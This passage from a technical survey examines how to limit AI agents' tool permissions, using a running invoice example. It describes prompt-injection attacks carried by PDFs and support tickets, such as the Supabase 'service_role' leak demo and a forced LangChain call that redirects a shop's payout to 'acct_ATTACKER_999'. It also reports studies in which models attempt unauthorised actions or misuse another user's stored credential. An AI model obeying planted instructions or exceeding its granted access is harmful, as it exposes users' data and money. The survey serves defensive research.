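`(user, operation, record) ∈ R  AND  (operation, record) ∈ T`

When Ana asks when invoice 212 is due, T could contain the single pair (read, 212):

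| Invoice | Ana may read it | In T | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | yes | yes | returned |
| 305 | yes | no | refused |
| 7311 | no | no | refused |

T can only take access away. If someone put invoice 7311 in T by mistake, the service would still refuse access to it, because Ana has no right to read it. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) recommends that companies layer controls in this way, reusing their existing permissions and adding limits for agents on top. Comparing a call with T is easy, but deciding what belongs in T and who should write it is much harder.

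### Naming the invoice in the token

Narrower scopes are the simplest start, but even `invoices.read` on its own covers all 400 of Ana's invoices. Defining a scope for each invoice, such as `invoices.read.212`, would require the company to create 10,000 scopes for reading alone. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds that limits on amounts would need a separate scope for each range.

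It isn't always clear which scope is narrowest. MCP recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when needed. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes a Microsoft Graph task for which either of two permissions is enough. Neither includes the other, and Microsoft rates them as equally privileged, so MCP's advice doesn't settle which one to request.

Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, let a client describe the access it wants in a structured form. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell defined them in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (2023), also known as RFC 9396. The client can send a list called `authorization_details` wherever it would use a scope for the same purpose. For Ana's question, the list needs one entry:

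```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "invoice",
    "locations": ["https://invoices.example"],
    "actions": ["read"],
    "identifier": "212"
  }
]
```

Only `type` is mandatory, and it determines which other fields the entry may contain. Several parties have to do their part before the entry protects anything:

- The company's API designers define the type `invoice`. RFC 9396 suggests common field names but leaves their permitted values to each API.
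- The client creates the entry for this request.
- The authorization server rejects unknown types and fields, asks the user for approval, and makes the approved entry available to the invoice service, for instance as a claim in the token.
- The invoice service compares every call with the entry. It returns invoice 212 and refuses invoice 305. A service that ignored the claim would return both.

The model shouldn't fill in `identifier`, because a supplier's PDF could then lead it to request a token for invoice 305. If Ana has invoice 212 open in the accounts application, its code can supply the number. She could also choose the invoice on the approval screen. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe a client that requests access to a medical record without knowing its number. The user selects the record, and the authorization server adds its identifier to the approved entry.

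RFC 9396 doesn't define a standard way to tell whether one entry is narrower than another. In some APIs, permission to write includes permission to read, so the authorization server needs rules for each type. Clients also have no standard way to look up what a type requires. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes publishing these requirements and adding an error for requests with insufficient details. This would help agents most when they connect to services their developers didn't know about.

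The company can also store the limits in its permission system instead of the token. *Task based authorization*, a guide to the open-source permission system OpenFGA, gives each task its own permissions. The company could give `task-881` read access to invoice 212, and the application would then check Ana's permissions and the task's separately. An administrator could remove the task's permissions when the work is finished. Tokens are less convenient for this. *OAuth Mission* (2026), a draft in the IETF's archive, points out that a scope or authorization detail doesn't record which task it serves and has no lifecycle of its own.

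### Deriving the limits from Ana's request

An authorization detail works well when someone knows the record in advance. For longer tasks, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, let a language model write the limits, but only from trusted information. Ana's question would go through these steps:

1. Before the agent starts, a separate model receives Ana's authenticated request and tool definitions that the company has reviewed. It doesn't see any invoices, e-mails or web pages.
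2. This model lists the calls that the task permits. Each entry contains a tool, a rule for each argument and, for calls that change something, a maximum number of uses.
3. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, compares each of the agent's calls with the list before the call runs.

The arguments can have three kinds of rule:

| Rule | Values it accepts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attested | the exact value in the user's request or in a trusted record | 212 in "When is invoice 212 due?" |
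| Derived | a value that a specified tool returned in this session | the contract number in invoice 212 |
| Free | any value | the language of a summary |

The list for Ana's question contains `get_invoice` with the attested number 212. If a PDF leads the agent to request invoice 305, the program refuses because the number doesn't match. Li and colleagues model the program as a Petri net, in which an action can happen only when the right markers are present. Text from tools can supply a value for a derived argument, but it can't create the marker that represents permission.

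This protection depends on the company classifying `number` as a sensitive argument. If it were free, a call for invoice 305 would pass. A derived rule can also accept a bad value if it comes from an allowed source. Suppose Ana asks the agent to compare invoice 212 with any related invoice, and suppliers fill in the "related invoice" field themselves. A supplier could enter 305, and the program would accept it.

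When a legitimate step is missing from the list, another isolated model reviews the proposed call and can add a permission for it. The program runs beside the agent, so the invoice service must still check Ana's own rights. The program doesn't need a copy of the company's access rules, because it only narrows what the service would allow.

#### What the tests found

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks. In AgentDojo, agents do everyday tasks while reading content that contains planted instructions. The team used 524 pairs of task and attack in which the attacker wanted a different tool, and 85 in which the attacker wanted to change an argument of a tool the task already used. A switch from invoice 212 to 305 belongs to the smaller group. GPT-4.1-mini wrote and reviewed the permissions, and Qwen3-max was one of four models that did the tasks:

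| Benchmark | Where the attack is | Attacks that succeed, without and with ToolFence | Attack-free tasks completed, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | outside content | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| MCPTox | tool descriptions | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
| ASB | tool results and stored memory | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% |
| AgentLAB | several records over a long task | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |

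In a separate test with Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, removing the argument rules raised the attack success rate from 5.1 to 24.0 per cent.

Two rival defences, CaMeL and AttriGuard, matched ToolFence in stopping every attack on AgentDojo. However, agents using ToolFence completed more of the attack-free tasks. Those using CaMeL completed only 43.1 per cent, while those using AttriGuard came much closer to ToolFence, at 61.2 per cent. The AgentDojo attacks used standard wordings, so an attacker who studied ToolFence might do better.

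AgentLAB's result is more worrying because the reviewing model sometimes approves a permission that is too broad. This happens when attackers spread their instructions over several records to make a harmful action look like a necessary step in the work.

### Having the service work out the expected call

Sharma and colleagues put a similar check in the resource server. In their system, PAuth, the user signs the text of the task, and each service receives it. A language model at the service translates the task into a short program, and ordinary software extracts from that program the calls the service should receive. For Ana's question, the invoice service should receive `get_invoice(number=212)`.

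Services also sign the values they return, so that other services can verify them. If Ana asks the agent to pay half of invoice 212, the invoice service might return a signed total of €1,200. The payment service then calculates that the payment must be €600. It rejects a payment of €601, or one of €600 to a different supplier. RFC 9396 can't express this limit in advance, because nobody knows the amount until the agent reads the invoice.

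When a call doesn't match, PAuth prompts the user for approval instead of refusing the call. A request for invoice 305 would fail the automatic check, but Ana could still approve it.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth with 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for example by changing a value or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls. As originally worded, 71 tasks ran without a question to the user. The other 29 were too vague or relied on instructions in a file. After the team reworded those 29, all 100 ran without a question.

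The team made the bad calls by altering correct ones, so the test shows that the comparison works when the translation is right. It is weaker evidence about everyday requests, and the team acknowledges that its tasks were favourable. PAuth also requires every participating service to see the text of Ana's task and run a language model on it. The model cost $0.002 to $0.038 per task on average.

### Matching scopes to the meaning of a task

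An authorization server could instead judge whether the scopes an agent requests make sense for its task. In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025), a trusted proxy in front of the agent records the user's original request and passes it to the authorization server, so the agent can't misrepresent it. A language model at the server then judges whether each requested tool suits the task.

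The team built a dataset from 12 real MCP servers and mixed suitable tool requests with unsuitable ones. GPT-4o wrote the tasks and also judged the requests:

| Tools the task needs | Approved requests that were suitable | Suitable requests that it approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 99% |
| 2 | 89% | 82% |
| 3 | 81% | 57% |

The last column matters most for ordinary work, because one refused tool can stop a whole task. If each of three tools has a 57 per cent chance of approval, all three will be approved about 19 per cent of the time. El Helou and colleagues measured a similar effect, with a false refusal rate of 78 per cent for complete three-tool tasks. On another dataset, whose tasks named their steps more explicitly, the model approved 86 per cent of suitable requests in three-tool tasks. GPT-4o is an old model, so a newer one might make fewer mistakes.

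A simpler method compared an ideal tool description with the real ones. It approved only 55 per cent of suitable requests, even when a task needed one tool. Other designs combine semantic matching with stricter tokens. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, mentions CAPMAS, which uses Macaroons, tokens to which a holder can add further restrictions.

For Ana's question, the matcher would probably approve `get_invoice` and refuse `approve_invoice`. It can't distinguish invoice 212 from invoice 305, because it uses only the tools' names and descriptions. To refuse invoice 305, the authorization server would have to compare Ana's words with an authorization detail that names the invoice. El Helou and colleagues didn't test that comparison.

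### Credentials that appear during the task

Some tool calls give an agent new means of access. Suppose Ana asks for the attachments to invoice 212, and the agent calls `create_download_key(number=212)`. The call is within the task, but the key it returns might open all 400 of her invoices.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, propose a separate decision about what such a call returns. For the download key, it would work like this:

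1. A program called a broker receives the key and quarantines it, so the agent can't use it.
2. The broker finds out what the key really permits from authenticated information supplied by the invoice service.
3. If those rights fit the task's limits, the broker activates the key. The agent receives only a reference to it, and the broker checks each later use.

A key for invoice 212 alone passes. A key that also opens invoice 305 stays in quarantine.

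Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that may spend $20 on a read-only computing service. The order, payment and delivery can all be valid, but the service may still come with an administrator's credential. A spending limit wouldn't catch this, or stop the agent from creating several free accounts. A refund doesn't help if the credential keeps working.

In tests, the rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The team wrote these cases itself, so they test the logic, not how often real services supply the necessary information. When that information is missing, the broker must refuse access to the resource, which could block a lot of legitimate work. If a service gives the key directly to the agent, the company needs a gateway to control how the key is used.

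The method covers new credentials, accounts, computing services and agents, but not records that an agent finds. For example, if a supplier sends a corrected version of invoice 212 under a new number, the agent needs a derived rule or a new approval to read it.

### When the request is vague

Ana's question is easy to turn into a limit because it names the invoice. If she writes "sort out the late suppliers", she names neither the records nor the actions. Surapani and colleagues give the example "triage these tickets", which states a goal but doesn't define the permitted operations, records or recipients. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) notes that any component extracting limits from free-form requests will make errors, and each error either blocks something the user wanted or allows something they didn't.

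OAuth grants too much access even for a request as exact as "transfer exactly $100 to Bob". Sharma and colleagues therefore treat vagueness as a separate problem. But 29 of their 100 tasks needed rewording, so a company that limits permissions to the task will have to deal with vagueness too.

One option is to let the working agent set any missing limits. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a model trained to set narrow limits for its helper agents. In one case, a boundary dispute, the model assigned the satellite images, survey data and legal text to separate helpers. It gave each helper only the tools and folders for its part, and the task still succeeded.

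Having the agent write its own limits can reduce careless access, but it's a poor defence against misleading text. If Ana's agent has already read a PDF containing an instruction to consult invoice 305, it may include 305 in the limits it writes. The request for that invoice would then pass every later check. The limits have to come from a source the PDF can't influence.

#### Limits from trusted input

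ToolFence meets this requirement at the start, because the model that writes the permissions is given only Ana's request and the reviewed tool definitions. For "sort out the late suppliers", ToolFence could permit a search for overdue invoices and then allow `get_invoice` only for invoice numbers in the results. If invoice 212 is overdue and 305 isn't, the agent can read 212 but not 305.

However, the initial list often leaves out a permission the task needs. In the test with Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, agents under attack completed 44.3 per cent of tasks with the full system. When the system could not add permissions during the task, they completed only 35.8 per cent, compared with 40.1 per cent with no defence. Attack success hardly changed on that benchmark, but AgentLAB shows that later additions can also let an attacker in.

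A trusted request can contain an attacker's text. In another ToolFence test, the program wrongly allowed 5 of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from one task in which the user's request gave the attacker's bank account as a new landlord's. Ana could make the same mistake by pasting a supplier's e-mail that mentions invoice 305 into the chat.

#### The user's approval

Ana could also approve the limits before work begins. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) suggests translating a natural-language request into structured permissions that a person can review. Ana would see "read invoice 212" and could remove invoice 305 if it appeared. She would have to answer one approval prompt per task, plus more when the agent needs further permissions.

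Approving every call separately is much more work. In Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three calls, and 26 of those needed at least five. These 44 tasks alone would produce at least 184 prompts. Many would involve intermediate values that the user never specified and can't easily verify. Li and colleagues cite evidence that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts, so repeated prompts may add little protection. Individual approval makes more sense for payments and outgoing e-mails than for every invoice the agent reads.

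An agent can also influence what the user approves. PAuth lets the agent replace a vague reference with a specific value and highlight the change for the user to confirm. If the agent has read a malicious PDF, that value could be 305. The protection then depends on Ana noticing it. The agent must not be able to operate the approval screen.

#### The operator's fixed policy

For routine work, the company that operates the agent can write the limits in advance. In the *Compromise Is Not Consequence* experiments, the researchers listed the permitted actions and resources for each task, and the model could not write or expand the list. The service checked each call against the list and returned any refusal to the agent, which could then try another step.

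Ana's company could add an "Ask about this invoice" button that permits the agent to read only the invoice on the screen. If she clicks it with invoice 212 open, the agent can't read invoice 305, whatever the PDF contains. She doesn't have to approve anything else, and no model has to interpret her question to decide what the agent may read.

The company would have to write and maintain a policy for each kind of task, and the agent would refuse legitimate work that nobody had foreseen. For example, if invoice 212 corrects an earlier one, the agent couldn't read the original until Ana opened it and asked again. That is a small inconvenience for a common question about one invoice, but a fixed policy doesn't suit "sort out the late suppliers" well, because the relevant records differ each time.

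## How far do deployed agents follow these rules?

When an MCP server calls the invoice service for Ana's agent, her permissions apply only if the server identifies her as the caller and uses her rights in its own request. Researchers have measured how thousands of servers identify their callers. There is much less evidence on whose rights the servers then use, and it comes from program code, a test of agent frameworks and a few published cases.

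### How public servers identify their callers

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such measurement of live servers. The team, led from Fudan University, searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected services, and found 28,715 addresses that looked like MCP servers. They sent each one the protocol's opening message and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers reviewed a random 100 of these and found one that was not an MCP server.

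| How the server identifies a caller | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

OAuth gives a server a standard way to identify the user making a request. A static token is a fixed secret that someone copies into the agent's settings. The server can still identify each user if every employee has a different token, but *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes organisations in which everyone shares the same one. Their logs show every action under one identity, and replacing the token means changing every employee's settings. A server with no authentication has no user identity to pass on, so its upstream calls will normally run under its own identity.

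Leaving a server open isn't always a mistake. MCP makes authorization optional, and a server that only returns public data doesn't need a login. Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of the open servers and found mostly tests and demonstrations, with no apparent sensitive data.

One server they found was a serious exception. A company had intended it for internal use, but anyone who could reach it could query more than 5,000 customer records containing names, e-mail addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. A login would have kept strangers out but wouldn't have limited what each employee could see, because a server with a single account for the customer database would still have given every logged-in user all the records. Limiting employees to their own customers would take an object-level check.

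The percentages count network addresses, not separate products. When the team later examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers, they removed 387 as duplicates, so an operator who runs many copies of one server can shift the totals. The search engines also miss servers on private networks, where a company would normally put its invoice server. The measurement appears to predate MCP's July 2026 revision.

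Two other counts found much less OAuth. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 live servers in July 2026 and found that 380 (91.8 per cent) didn't have OAuth. This figure is inflated because Padilla left out servers that answered his opening message with an authentication error, which is how a server that follows MCP's authorization rules should respond to a caller without a token.

A server without OAuth may still require a key, but in the cases Padilla reported, the static tokens were often predictable or empty. In his scan of 21 July, 106 of 464 servers (about 23 per cent) let callers use tools without any credential. Three days later, 193 of the 464 had disappeared, so such counts go out of date quickly.

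*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) covers the code of more than 5,200 open-source servers. Of these, 88 per cent needed credentials, 53 per cent relied on long-lived keys or personal tokens, and 8.5 per cent used OAuth. Skverer's company, Astrix, sells protection for such credentials. Under the MCP specification, developers should not use its OAuth rules for servers that people run on their own computers. The sample probably includes many such servers, which would partly explain the low OAuth figure.

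### How 119 servers handled a login

Zhou and colleagues also tested how well the OAuth logins worked, but only on 119 of the 2,428 OAuth servers. Their method needed servers that let a new client register automatically, and 1,118 advertised this. From those, the team removed:

- 387 duplicates
- 32 servers that turned out to need no authentication
- 316 with strict company access controls
- 207 that failed to connect or run
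- 50 that didn't support automatic registration after all
- 7 that answered a login request without any action by the user.

The remaining 119 servers all accept unknown clients, which is one of the things the team tested, and the 316 servers with strict access controls are missing from the sample. Because the sample isn't random, the results can't be used to estimate the rate of flaws among all OAuth servers, let alone all MCP servers.

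Every one of the 119 had at least one of the nine flaws the team looked for:

| Flaw | Servers |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any return address | 114 |
| PKCE is missing or weakened | 81 |
| The approval page doesn't show the return address | 72 |
| The server doesn't properly compare the return address with the registered one | 28 |
| The server accepts a client identifier that nobody registered | 12 |
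| The server requires PKCE from its client but doesn't use it upstream | 12 |
| An attacker can alter a return address stored inside `state` | 7 |
| An authorization code works more than once | 6 |
| `state` is missing or predictable | 3 |

These rows add up to 335, but the paper reports 325 confirmed flaws. The difference is too small to affect the findings.

The problem is less serious than the figure of 114 suggests. A server that accepts unknown clients will often accept unknown return addresses, because each web application has its own. An attacker must still persuade a user to open a link and approve the request. This is much easier if the approval page doesn't show where the authorization code will go, as on 72 of the servers. Zhou and colleagues recommend that servers accept only return addresses that match a list of permitted patterns.

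Login flaws can let an attacker pass a correct check of the user's permissions. One of the tested servers manages database projects and sends users to an upstream login. It put the return address inside the `state` value without protecting it against changes. An attacker could replace the address, send Ana the altered link and receive her authorization code after she logged in. The attacker's later requests would then arrive in Ana's name, and even a service that checked her permissions on every record would approve requests for anything she is allowed to read.

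Of the 119 servers, 81 also obtained access to another service for the user. (The PKCE figure is also 81, but this is a coincidence.) For example, a server for the note-taking application Notion sends the user to log in to Notion and receives a Notion token. MCP allows servers to get a separate upstream token this way, and the server's access therefore starts with a particular user's approval.

But the team's tests ended with the login and didn't record which token a server attached to its upstream request when an agent later called a tool. A server could keep Ana's Notion token and use it to answer Ben's requests, or forward its client's token upstream, and still pass all nine tests.

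### Whose rights do servers use upstream?

No published study seems to have counted how many MCP servers practise token passthrough, or how many call upstream APIs with the user's rights. Outsiders can't see the requests a server sends upstream. A researcher could test a server by requesting the same record through it from two accounts, only one of which is allowed to read the record. If both accounts received it, the server or the upstream API would be ignoring the user's rights. But the researcher would have to set up suitable accounts and records at every upstream service, which is hard for thousands of servers.

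There is some evidence that developers run into passthrough. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026), which takes examples from discussions in public code repositories, includes a category for tokens with the wrong audience and tokens that servers forward upstream without properly verifying them. The category confirms that the fault occurs but does not show how often.

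*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how far deployed agents follow these rules. The team used a program to analyze the code of 6,137 MCP server projects. It traced each tool call from its arrival to the operation it performs, such as reading a file, and looked for an authorization check along the way. If the code contained a check but the program couldn't determine whether it applied to each call, the team ran the server on their own machine and tried the call.

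They classed 2,846 projects (46.4 per cent) as insecure because the server had no check or reused an earlier authorization no matter who was calling. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. The paper also breaks the results down by type:

| What the server does | Projects |
|---|---|
| Never checks authorization | 1,279 |
| Checks once and saves the result for later calls | 242 |
| Checks while running, but relies on shared state or covers only some calls | 1,639 |
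| Checks every call properly | 2,554 |

The first three rows overlap because some projects have more than one of these faults. Judging by the paper's percentages, the breakdown covers about 5,400 projects. The 2,846 insecure projects are about 53 per cent of those and 46.4 per cent of all 6,137.

Both figures probably overstate the danger to users, because many MCP servers run on one person's computer. If Ana's laptop runs a server that saves her login, and only her agent can reach it, every call still uses her rights. The attack that Huang and colleagues describe works only if someone else can send calls to that server, for instance because a team shares it over a network.

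The study can also miss a confused deputy. A server could count as secure because it checks Ana's token on every call, even if it then queries the invoice service under its own account.

Huang and colleagues recommend tying the saved authorization to a separate session for each connection, but MCP has since removed protocol-level sessions. Their sample code also identifies the client application rather than the user, which isn't enough when several people use the same application.

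### What agent frameworks check before running a tool

Developers often build an agent's host with a framework, a software library that takes the tool call the model wrote and runs the matching function. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three such products to find out whether they decide, before running a tool, if the call's particular values are permitted:

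| Framework | Limits it applies by default | Decides whether the values are permitted |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | the tool exists, and its arguments usually have the right form | no |
| LlamaIndex | the tool exists | no |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | the developer's list of allowed actions, and the permissions of the API key | no |

The last of these is for payments through Stripe. A developer can block an agent from issuing any refunds, but if the developer allows them, the toolkit passes whatever amount and payment the model supplies to Stripe.

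To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a tool for changing the bank account that receives a shop's income. He replaced the model's response with a fixed one, `update_payout_account(account=acct_ATTACKER_999)`. LangChain ran the tool, which changed the shop's payout account to the attacker's. A companion test showed the same gap in LlamaIndex. The shop was simulated, so no money moved. He based the Stripe finding only on reading the toolkit's code, and Stripe's remote MCP server may contain checks that he couldn't see.

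He doesn't call this a vulnerability in the frameworks, which seems fair. A framework has no information about who may change which account, and its designers leave that check to the developer. If the developer doesn't add one, the framework provides no protection, and the outcome depends on the service that receives the call and the credential sent with it.

The fixed response also does not show how often a real model would write such a call. In a companion benchmark by the same author, a planted text presented an unauthorised action as necessary for the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60 per cent of trials on average, and 15 leading models did so in 19 per cent. Some models in each group were far from their group's average.

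#### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic also wrote a control called ScopeGate, an ordinary program without a language model that inspects each call before the tool runs. It allows a call only if:

1. the company's policy lists the tool
2. every restricted argument has a permitted value
3. any payment amount is a finite number from zero up to a set limit
4. the host has supplied an idempotency key, an identifier that prevents the same payment from running twice, if the tool requires one.

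ScopeGate refuses everything else, including any call that causes an error in ScopeGate itself. It blocked the payout change because the policy listed only the shop's real account, `acct_MERCHANT_001`. The company operating the agent writes this policy, and no part of it may come from a model.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 hand-written attempts to get around the rules | 0 allowed |
| 29 unauthorised calls by an attacking model, which read the reason for each refusal | 0 allowed |
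| 10 legitimate calls | 0 refused |
| 10 unauthorised payouts attempted by a payment agent running Latam-GPT | 10 refused |

These are good results on an easy comparison. A program that compares an account number with a list containing only one should reject every other number, however the attacker disguises it. The hand-written tests were still useful because they exposed an error in an earlier version, which accepted "not a number", a special value in programming, as a payment amount. The ten legitimate calls are too few to show that ScopeGate rarely blocks real work. At the 95 per cent confidence level, the true rate of wrongful refusals could be as high as 26 per cent.

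All of this is the work of one independent author, who designed the control and its tests. He limits his claims to the attacks he tried, and he has published the code so that others can repeat them.

ScopeGate doesn't check a user's rights. The published procedure reads only the idempotency key from a call's context, and the permitted values are the same for everyone under a given policy. If Ana's company listed all 10,000 invoices as permitted because the accounts department needs them, ScopeGate would allow her agent's call for invoice 7311. The company could load a different list for each user, but that would mean copying the invoice service's permissions into the agent's host.

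The payout example shows the opposite weakness. If the user is the shop's owner, a service that checks only the user's rights will allow the change, because the owner may choose any account, but ScopeGate will refuse the change. An agent that moves money needs both controls.

### When a shared or powerful credential crosses the boundary

#### Slack messages through one account

Huang and colleagues examined several servers, including one for Slack, a workplace chat service, and one for reports on Amazon cloud costs. Each logs in once, at startup, with a powerful credential and uses it for every later call. Anyone who can reach the Slack server can therefore read or post messages with that credential's access. Slack can't distinguish these requests from legitimate ones, because the credential is genuine. The team found this by analysing the code and doesn't report that anyone had exploited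 it.

Adding a login to the Slack server would keep out strangers, but an employee allowed to log in could still read any channel open to the shared account. Checking the credential's audience wouldn't help, since the credential is meant for Slack. If the server used each employee's own Slack token, Slack could apply that employee's permissions and block private channels they don't belong to.

#### A support ticket and Supabase's service role

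Supabase hosts databases, and its MCP server lets coding assistants work with them. In a demonstration by a team called General Analysis, a software company kept its support tickets in the same database as private data. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* sets out who could do what:

- Customers could create tickets and add messages to their own.
- Support staff could read and answer tickets but couldn't open the sensitive tables.
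- The developer's coding assistant, Cursor, connected with a key called `service_role`, which bypasses row-level security and can query any table.

In one scenario, an attacker posing as a customer put instructions for an agent in a ticket, and a developer then asked Cursor to show the latest ticket. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), the planted instructions could make the agent fetch private data and write it into a text field that the attacker could see. Willison (2025) also makes clear that this was a staged scenario, not a known breach.

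The database had suitable rules, but the assistant connected as `service_role`, which bypasses them. If it had used the support staff's role instead, the database would have blocked access to the sensitive tables, and the assistant could still have shown a ticket.

Limiting the agent to the developer's own permissions might not have stopped the leak. A developer who maintains the whole database may be entitled to read every table, in which case the agent could read the leaked data without exceeding those permissions. The agent would then have needed narrower access for the task, such as to support tickets only. A read-only connection would also have blocked this route, because the agent couldn't have written the data back into the ticket. A login and an audience check would have made no difference, since the developer was properly connected.

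#### Asana's customers

Asana, which makes project management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025, as Lyons reported in The Register. On 4 June, it found a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to MCP users in another. SANS's *NewsBites* (2025) reports that Asana disabled the server from 5 to 17 June. According to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, and the exposed data could include tasks, comments and uploaded files.

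UpGuard (2025) quotes Asana's notice that the exposure was limited to the MCP user's permissions. This presumably refers to the user whose data leaked, because someone at another company wouldn't have had any permissions in that user's organization.

Asana didn't explain the coding error in its incident report, as Lyons noted, so outsiders can't tell whether a shared credential caused the incident. The server might have confused two connections, or returned one customer's saved results to another. Asana later reset all connections, and users had to reconnect. The reset is consistent with a mix-up between connections, but it is also an ordinary precaution.

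Nothing suggests that the users had logged in improperly, so stronger authentication probably wouldn't have prevented the exposure. Checking the caller's permission for each object the server returned would have prevented it, if the server still had the right identity for the caller. If the bug had attached another customer's identity to the request, that customer's data would have passed the check. To prevent that, the server would have to take the user's identity from the token on each request and store any saved results under that identity.

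#### Another user's login in the agent's memory

An agent's long-term memory can cause a similar mix-up. *Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of applications, and gave them a shared memory containing 763 past logins from all users. For 84.7 per cent of the applications the tasks required, the memory returned another user's credential, though the agents rarely used it.

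The agents behaved very differently in a stress test. The team removed the user's own credential from the memory and presented another person's as if it were the user's. Seven agents then used it in 80 to 94 per cent of runs, and changed the other person's account in up to 43 per cent. Some of these runs still passed the benchmark's official check. The test deliberately creates the worst conditions, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

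An object-level check doesn't protect against this, because if Ana's agent presents Ben's credential, the service looks up Ben's permissions and finds that he may make the request. So and colleagues recommend that agent memory always record whose credential it holds. It would be safer to keep credentials out of the memory and have the host's code choose the token from the session in which Ana logged in.
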